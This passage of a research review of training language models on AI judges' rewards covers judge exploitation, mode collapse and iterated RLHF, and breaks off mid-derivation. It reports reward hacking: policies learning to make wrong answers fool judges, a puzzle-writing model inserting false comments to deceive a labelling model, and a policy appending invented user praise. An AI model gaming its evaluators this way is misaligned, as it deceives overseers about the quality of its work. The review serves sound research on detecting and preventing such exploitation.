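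A policy that is usually right has few wrong answers for the judge to overrate, but developers have most to gain from training on tasks where the policy is still often wrong. Zhou created this situation artificially by switching reasoning off, but it also occurs naturally. With reasoning on, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and the gap was already 0.275 before training. Even without training, having the judge choose the best of 16 programs for each problem widened the gap from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

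### Why the errors fooled other judges

A different judge might catch these mistakes, since it would have different weaknesses. Zhou showed the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to four judges not used in the training. The figures come from one run on the full test set.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65% | 91% |
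| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

Requiring all three model families to accept an answer still let through 55% of wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone accepted. The average over three runs was 65%.

Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds mainly to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, so each accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 12.5% of wrong answers, but because they tend to accept the same convincing ones, all three accept about 37%. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the same three judges will all accept about 73%.

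The three judges already shared many weaknesses before training. They unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with the 24% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Training then moved the policy's answers towards those shared weaknesses. Llama's smaller increase suggests that some of what the policy learned was specific to Qwen and Gemma.

Using the three judges' unanimous verdict as the training reward did not help. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Averaging several reward models works differently, but it also depends on the models making different mistakes.

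### Committing to an answer first

Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if it was uncertain, but this had little effect, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. He then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing answers, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if it matched the judge's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

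A judge that solves the problems independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its error rate, which for this judge was about 7%. A rate of 71.9% means the judge was not solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were. The answer it was shown probably determined its verdict. Once the judge has to commit to a number, only that number counts, so a persuasive explanation has no further effect.

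Some of the improvement may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while a Qwen judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers could write up to 2,048, with reasoning switched on. The Qwen judge's false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%, and the pass rate did not inflate in any of three runs. In a similar test with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In both tests, the better reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

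The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy it supervised, which was the same model with reasoning off, got most of them wrong. A model judging itself at the limit of its ability has no such advantage. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its committed answer will match the policy's wrong one, and sampling more answers will not reveal the error.

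It also needs an answer that software can compare. Two good essays on the same subject may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge that wrote its own essay first could not grade another by checking whether the two match. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work. Policies still exploited Liu and colleagues' judge when it used rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written in advance, so fixing a rubric beforehand is not enough by itself.

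### The theoretical case for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding can stabilise a model instead of making it collapse. In the paper's version of self-rewarding, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, rather than a verdict the model writes. The model therefore gives the highest rewards to the answers it is most likely to write.

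Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy shows what an ideal round does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta\big) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers. If the model starts by writing one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, it writes the more common answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three.

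Real training learns from a limited sample, and the theorem bounds the resulting error. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

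$\kappa_0$ measures how uncertain the starting model is, as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. Its effect shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, for example, each extra round divides the effect by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues argue that this shrinkage explains why experiments show quick early gains followed by a plateau. They also prove that a single round can fail often, whatever the algorithm, if $\kappa_0$ is about as large as the number of examples.

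The proof assumes that the family of models being trained includes the ideal policy for the training objective. It also assumes that the most likely answer always has a probability of at least $c$ and a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma$ over the second most likely. These conditions are plausible for short answers but hard to meet for long ones. If a model gives its most likely word a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. At that value of $c$, 10,000 examples a round are too few for the bound to guarantee anything useful. Long answers also have many near-copies that differ by a word or two, which makes the margin small.

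The theorem guarantees that the model will settle on the answer it was most likely to give at the start, whether or not that answer is correct. If the correct answer starts at 40% and each wrong one at 10% or less, training makes the correct answer more likely. But a common misconception that starts at 50% becomes nearly certain. This is consistent with Zhou's experiments, where training raised the judge's approval rate without making the answers more accurate. The theorem also implies a loss of variety, since in the ideal case the model ends up giving a single answer to each prompt.

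Self-labelling is most promising where a model's most common answer is usually correct. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) relies on this. The model solves a maths problem many times, the most frequent final answer becomes the label, and DPO trains the model to prefer solutions that reach it. For programming problems, the method runs the model's programs on the same inputs and treats the most common output as the expected one. No judge has to assess how convincing a solution looks. Mathstral-7B, a maths model, improved from 58.3% to 68.6% on the MATH benchmark, but some of the labels came from the stronger GPT-4o, so self-labelling accounts for only part of the gain.

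## Why do the outputs grow alike?

While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally overoptimised a GPT model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The GPT model steered every story it had to continue to a wedding party. Most of the transitions made sense, but at least once it ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and quotes Christiano's explanation. The reward model predicted sentiment poorly and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scored highest however the story began.

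Any one of these stories might have been good, but as a set they were too alike. The reward model scored each text separately, so the thousandth wedding story scored as high as the first. A judge that compares two answers to the same prompt also can't detect repetition across the whole set, so a policy's outputs can grow alike even when the judge makes no mistake about any single answer.

### Why training favours one answer

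Without a penalty, training maximises the policy's average score, which is highest when the policy writes only top-scoring answers. If one answer scores 0.90 and another 0.89, the best policy always writes the first. If both score 0.90, a policy that always writes one of them is as good as a policy that writes any mixture of the two, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

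In practice, training tends to break such ties in favour of the more common answer. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. The average policy-gradient update then changes the weight of answer $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. Say the policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and A and B score 1 while C scores 0. The average score is 0.8, so the update is 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. A gains three times as fast because the policy samples it three times as often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse follows from maximising expected reward itself, which would explain why it persists even when developers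 tune their penalties carefully.

The KL penalty softens this. The penalised objective from the first section can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^* = \tfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$$

Only the last term depends on the policy $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Every answer the reference model could generate still has some probability under $\pi^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents collapse.

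But a probability can be above zero and still be negligible. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the opposite argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They compare two answers under the best policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, a score lead of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 22,000. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model. An answer that the reference model writes 100 times as often as another with the same score therefore stays 100 times as common, whatever the value of $\beta$.

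A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the reference model's variety, but as Lanchantin and colleagues note, it also keeps the policy closer to a model that people like less.

### What repeated rounds add

So far the reference model has stayed fixed. In many pipelines it doesn't, because each round starts from the last round's policy and uses it as the new reference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out what happens over many such rounds with IPO, the loss that aims for a finite gap between two answers. One ideal round gives

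$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(b\, w_t(y)\big)$$

Here $w_t(y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer drawn from that round's samples. The inverse temperature $b$ is $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is IPO's penalty strength, so a larger $b$ means a weaker penalty.

For example, two answers might start out equally likely, with a judge that prefers the first 70% of the time and $b = 5$. Against a random draw from the two, the first answer wins 60% of the time and the second 40%, counting a match against itself as half a win. The difference of 0.2 in win rate, multiplied by 5, adds 1 to the log-odds of the first answer. After one round, the policy therefore writes the first answer 73% of the time.

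| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous round's policy | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99.3% |
| The original model | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

With a moving reference, each round adds 1 to the log-odds. If the judge always preferred the first answer, each round would add 2.5, and that answer's probability would reach 99.3% after two rounds.

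*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats training on preferences as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the preferences as evidence. On that view, moving the reference each round means counting the same evidence again. After five rounds with one judge, the policy is as confident as if five independent judges had each reported the same 70% preference.

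In this calculation, the policy learns the judge's 70% preference exactly, so more or fresher labels would not change the table. A 99.3% probability of giving the first answer may be a good result if that answer really is better, but if the judge merely favors it for its length, training has turned a mild bias into a near-certainty. Keeping the original reference limits both the damage from a biased preference and the gain from a correct one.

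### When the process settles, collapses or cycles

Chen and colleagues also study the cases in between. In their model, the reference is a blend of the previous policy, with share $\alpha$, and the original model. A share $\lambda$ of the answers to compare comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source.

In the two-answer example, the log-odds after each round are $\alpha$ times their previous value, plus 1, so they approach $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the limit is 2, and the preferred answer levels off at 88%. With $\alpha = 0.8$ it levels off at 99.3%, the same share it reaches after five rounds with a fully moving reference. The second answer disappears only at $\alpha = 1$.

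With more than two answers, the outcome depends on whether the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking. Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the judge's preference for a first answer over a third is at least as strong as both its preference for the first over the second and its preference for the second over the third. They prove that when preferences are strict and strongly transitive, a fully moving reference drives the probability of the top answer to 1. With a partly fixed reference, that probability stays below 1, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to writing a single answer as $b\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows.

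The factor $\lambda$ matters because on-policy sampling widens the gap in win rate between the best answers as poor answers become rarer. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 95%. Against A or B, A's win rate is 0.2 higher than B's. Against C, it is only 0.05 higher, because both nearly always win. If half the sampled answers are C, A leads B by 0.125 on average. As training removes C, the lead grows to 0.2, so the policy's probability shifts from B to A faster.

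Preferences can also run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A judge might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its detail. There is then no best answer to collapse onto. If each preference has probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and both the original reference and the fixed source treat the three answers equally, the even mixture becomes unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 b^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

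and a policy that starts near it keeps oscillating. With 70% preferences, $b = 5$ and fully on-policy sampling, this happens when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.82. A separate theorem guarantees that the policy settles, from any starting point, when $\alpha$ is below about 0.13. With a fully moving reference, any amount of on-policy sampling makes the even mixture unstable.

To test whether realistic preferences behave this way, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of 35,331 model responses that people had rated on several qualities. They took four responses to a prompt, picked one quality at random for each pair, and converted the difference in ratings into a probability that one response would be preferred to the other. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 cyclic ones. They then ran the formula for 3,000 rounds on each set.

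On the transitive sets, raising $\alpha$ or $b\lambda$ drove the average entropy of the final policy close to zero. Entropy is zero when the policy always gives the same answer and highest when it gives all four equally often. On the cyclic sets, the same changes made the oscillations larger on average. A parallel analysis of DPO gave the same qualitative results. These simulations used four fixed answers and did not train a language model. They show that ordinary human preferences can produce both failures, but a real policy can also write new answers, and real training rarely reaches the ideal policy in each round.

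### How researchers measure variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct runs of one to five words and adjusts for length. The second uses the model Sentence-BERT to turn each output into a vector that represents its meaning, then takes 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. The third uses a classifier to find pairs of sentences in which one contradicts or implies the other. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

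A newer measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many truly different outputs a sample contains. It starts from a table of similarities between the $n$ outputs, divides it by $n$, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Sixteen identical outputs score 1, and sixteen completely dissimilar ones score 16. Eight copies of one output and eight of a completely dissimilar one score 2.

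Kirk and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, on summaries and on general instructions. Reinforcement learning substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a single prompt. On some measures it also made outputs for different prompts more alike, which suggests that the models write in a similar style whatever the prompt. However, the trained models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of input. Because the labels came from people, this loss of variety can occur without an AI judge.

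### How much variety is lost

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked variety through each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The Think version learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the imitation stage of Think, then learned from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The table gives the share of the base model's variety left after each stage, measured with Sentence-BERT.

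| Version | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 different outputs to about 1.8. On school maths it fell to 1.3, so sixteen samples contained little more variety than a single output.

Most of Think's loss of variety happened before any judge had compared two answers. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct, whose preference data included pairs judged by GPT models, but Instruct also had more variety before DPO. Karouzos and colleagues changed the data and the starting point together, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the loss the judge caused. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept their variety but gained far less skill, solving 50–61% of the school maths problems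 compared with 93% for Think.

More varied vocabulary can mask the fact that a model's stories are becoming more similar. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for distinct word runs rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its Sentence-BERT score, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Larger models may be more affected. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base models and their instruction-tuned counterparts by labelling features such as the location and measuring the entropy of the labels. The tuned models' stories were much less varied, and in most comparisons variety fell as model size increased.

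Training on some prompts also reduces the variety of outputs on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced variety even on questions the model had not yet solved. With the same number of attempts, the trained model eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did. This is a particular problem for repeated training, because a later round can reinforce a better answer only if the model still produces one.

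Narrowing is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for the task, and that imitation training can raise or lower variety towards the level in the training data, so the choice of examples matters. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from several differently trained models, though they doubt that this alone would raise the final level of variety, since Think and Instruct ended up at similar levels.

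### Separating useful narrowing from harmful narrowing

Training is meant to remove some variety. If a model gives five different answers to a sum, at most one is right, and training on a good judge's labels should remove the others. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all outputs and once across only the correct ones. If variety falls across all outputs but not among the correct ones, the model has lost only mistakes, but if it falls in both, the model has also stopped writing some of its good answers.

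The share of the loss of variety that remained among correct outputs was below 10% on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, 57–64% on maths and 83% on instructions with strict formatting rules. So most of the narrowing on the programming tasks was useful, while most of it on the formatting task was not.

Losing variety among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy, in which a model samples many solutions and the most frequent answer is taken. On school maths, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but the pattern also appears between models of equal accuracy. Of two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems, the one with twice the variety among its correct answers gained 15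 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, narrowing its outputs toward that answer makes it less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting among sampled answers lowered the accuracy of every model, and taking more samples made the misconception more likely to win.

Creative writing has no set of correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged stories from Think and Instruct better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the number of different stories in 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who wants one story benefits from this exchange, but a publisher who wants a hundred would get many versions of much the same few stories.

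### Preferring rare good answers

Lanchantin and colleagues tackle the problem when they choose preference pairs. Standard DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), contrasts a rare good answer with a common poor one:

1. Sample a pool of answers to one prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put every answer close to the top score in a good set, and every answer close to the bottom score in a poor set. A threshold $\rho$ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
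3. Take the most unusual answer in the good set as the winner and the least unusual answer in the poor set as the loser.
4. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 20%, the good set contains every answer that scores at least 8. The method can then prefer an unusual answer that scores 8 to a familiar one that scores 10. At $\rho = 0$, the method is the same as standard DPO. An answer counts as unusual if the policy gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model picks it as the most different.

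In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The researchers sampled 10,000 descriptions from each trained model and divided the number of distinct names, cities and occupations by the number of valid descriptions. The table gives the average. The DivPO results use word frequency to measure rarity.

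| Training method | Fixed training data | On-policy training data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of valid answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 54.1% |

Training on fresh samples from the policy made DPO's narrowing worse, because as the policy's outputs grew alike, so did the data for its next update. With DivPO, training on fresh samples increased variety, because the new samples showed which answers had become common. A separate reward model gave the DPO and DivPO outputs almost the same quality score. But training used a simple rule to decide which descriptions were valid, so this test did not involve a judge with its own preferences.

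In a second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the lists. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then turned each list into a one-paragraph story, producing 16 stories for each title.

| Source of the five words | Distinct words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
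|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 30\%$ | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

At 10%, DivPO recovered about half of the variety that DPO had removed and kept about half of DPO's gain in quality. At 30%, the stories were more varied than the original model's but scored slightly lower on quality. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, was not a good substitute for DivPO on the character task because it sharply reduced quality.

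ArmoRM both selected the story pairs and graded the results, so its scores might not show a real loss of quality. DivPO may even help a policy find exploits. If an answer scores well only because the judge overrates it, and the policy rarely writes it, DivPO will favour it over better answers that the policy writes more often.

### Changing the reward

Other methods leave the pairs alone and adjust the scores. GX-Chen and colleagues start from their formula for the odds between two answers. The best policy writes two answers equally often when

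$$r(y_1) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) = r(y_2) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)$$

Their method, MARA, takes a good answer that the reference model already writes often and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until this condition holds. At $\beta = 0.1$, an equally good answer that is 100 times rarer needs a bonus of about 0.46. Only answers that already score well get the bonus, so MARA does not encourage unusual nonsense. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

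*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the answer's probability so that an answer no longer gains merely because the policy samples it often. In the example with answers A, B and C, the update would now lower A and raise B until the policy wrote A half the time and B half the time.

Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would be enough. Forward KL reverses the usual KL divergence, so it mainly penalizes a policy for no longer writing what the reference model would. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that developers have neglected such alternatives as a way to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues find that switching to forward KL is not enough, because the best policy under that objective can still concentrate on one kind of answer. Their adjusted rewards worked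 with either penalty.

All these methods spread probability over answers the judge rates highly. If the judge overrates refusals, a more varied policy may simply refuse in more ways.

A judge that measures variety can also make mistakes. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The system was meant to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. In one test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments saying its code needed skills such as tree traversal, although the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model included those skills in its labels, and the archive filled with puzzles that differed mainly in their descriptions. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before labelling, so the second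 model saw only the code.

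## Do fresh labels each round help?

As training changes what the policy writes, the reward model goes out of date, or "stale", as Lee and colleagues call it. Suppose one in 10,000 of the original policy's answers includes a false claim to have checked the facts, and a developer has the judge label 2,000 answers. That sample will probably not include the claim, so the reward model may score it highly by accident. If it does, training will make the claim common. Once half the policy's answers contain it, a new sample of 2,000 will include about 1,000 examples, which the judge can mark down, or reward if it makes the same mistake.

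DPO on a fixed set of pairs has the same problem, often from the first step, because a different model may have written the responses in those pairs. Guo and colleagues illustrated this with GPT-2 Large, which gave clearly lower probabilities to text from PaLM 2 than to its own.

### Asking the judge at every step

Guo and colleagues replaced the fixed pairs with online AI feedback, in which the policy writes new answers at every training step and a frozen judge compares them. They trained the extra-small version of PaLM 2 with the large version as the judge. Gemini Pro, a different Google model, then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

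On Reddit summaries, DPO on fixed human labels improved quickly, but its win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500. With online feedback, the win rate kept rising and was higher than the offline one after step 4,000. Human raters compared the best version of each policy, so the late drop does not explain their preferences. They preferred the online policy in 64% of cases and the offline one in 8%, and called the rest ties. They also preferred the online policy with the other two losses, by 65% to 4% for IPO and 71% to 2% for SLiC.

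These comparisons changed both the source of the labels and their freshness, because the fixed labels came from people and the fresh ones from PaLM 2. Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. The table shows how often the online policy's summaries won, according to Gemini Pro.

| Judge | Against the starting model | Against DPO on fixed human labels | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
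| Extra-small | 82% | 36% | 50% |
| Small | 87% | 47% | 64% |
| Large | 95% | 82% | 87% |

On summarization, fresh labels from the extra-small judge did worse than old human labels, although human raters scored the two policies about equally (3.41 and 3.46 out of 5). Lee and colleagues had found that this judge agreed with human preferences on summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. Using fresh labels did not make up for these errors. On helpfulness, with a larger policy, the same judge's fresh labels beat the fixed human labels in 59% of comparisons.

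Guo and colleagues also compared two policies whose preference labels came, directly or indirectly, from the same large judge. The judge labelled answers directly for one policy. The other was trained with DPO on its current answers, but a fixed reward model, trained earlier on the judge's labels, picked the winners. This second policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the first. The reward model's errors account for the difference, but the test doesn't show whether they arose because the reward model was out of date or because it had copied the judge imperfectly.

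Direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues' name for having the judge itself score each answer, avoids a stale reward model in the same way. With the extra-small PaLM 2 as the judge, human raters preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a reward model. With the large judge, a policy trained through a reward model reached 71%. Asking a small judge directly may work as well as having a much larger one label the data once, though nobody compared those two policies with each other.

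Fresh labels did not prevent every unwanted behaviour. In early tests on helpfulness, Guo and colleagues' policy tended to end its answers with an invented reply from the user, such as "That's very helpful, thank you!", even though the judge compared current answers at every step. The researchers stopped this by telling the judge to treat such answers as unhelpful. They could also control length by changing the judge's instructions. Helpfulness answers averaged about 120 tokens under the normal instructions and about 40 when the instructions favoured very short ones, though human ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26.

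Labelling at every step also requires many labels. Guo and colleagues saw a change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices, that many labels would cost about $15,000 from an AI judge and $170,000 from people. A cheaper compromise is to collect labels in rounds and retrain the reward model between rounds.

### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this compromise over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The gold model then graded the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.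 Wolf and colleagues ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's and the gold model's scores narrowed with each round, but most configurations gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

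Pooling the labels from every round worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as any single round's set, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more labels reduce overoptimisation. Using only the latest round's labels is a cleaner test of freshness, since that version never had more data than the first round. It also avoided the collapse, so fresh labels helped even without more of them. A mixture of old and new labels, limited to the size of one round, did slightly better than the latest labels alone and worse than the full pool.

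Each new reward model also became outdated within its own round. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, because averages can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring answers. The distributions grew closer until the policy was writing answers like the most recently labelled ones, then moved apart as further training made its answers less like them. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first.

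Keeping old reward models was less useful than keeping old labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the models so far worked about as well as using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the labels.

### Restarting the policy

The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the labels. Wolf and colleagues tried starting each round from the original model, from the last round's policy, and from a blend of the last round's initial and final weights.

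Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted with the same kind of label mixture improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which leaves the new reward model few different answers to choose between.

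Blended policies improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but blending could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds and carries over only the improved reward model. But the original model remains the reference for the KL penalty, so drift does not build up from round to round.

### How correct labels can reinforce an error

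Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits, which they call alignment collapse. The policy's answers become the reward model's training data, so they influence the scores the policy receives later. The paper attributes the problem to ordinary training ignoring this influence.

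This can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose an answer's true quality is $6n - n^2$, where $n$ is its length in hundreds of words, but the reward model can only score it as $wn$. After each round, the developer fits the weight $w$ to correct labels on the policy's latest answers.

| Length of the policy's answers (words) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
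| True quality | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Weight after retraining | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever length the policy's answers have reached, the retrained reward model scores them correctly. At 400 words, for example, it multiplies the length in hundreds of words, 4, by a weight of 2 and gets the true quality, 8. But while the weight is positive, the model scores longer answers higher, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers until they reach 600 words, where their quality is 0.

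The process is then stable, because a weight of zero doesn't push the policy in either direction, and retraining on the policy's answers gives zero again. Wolf and colleagues discuss this kind of stability as a possible end point for repeated rounds, because a stable reward model is as accurate as it can be on the answers of the policy trained with it. They add that rounds may never settle, since a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. The example shows that even if they settle, the answers may be worthless.

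### The two-part gradient

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\phi$ the reward model's. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the policy's average score minus its KL penalty, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the weights that the reward model ends up with after retraining on that policy's answers. A policy that took the retraining into account would maximise $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

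$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first part treats the reward model as fixed, and PPO and similar methods follow only this part. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, captures how changing the policy's answers would change the retrained reward model, and how that would change the policy's score.

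To calculate it, they use the fact that retraining minimises the reward model's loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$. The slope of the loss with respect to $\phi$ is therefore zero at $\phi^*$, and it must stay zero as the policy changes. Differentiating that condition gives

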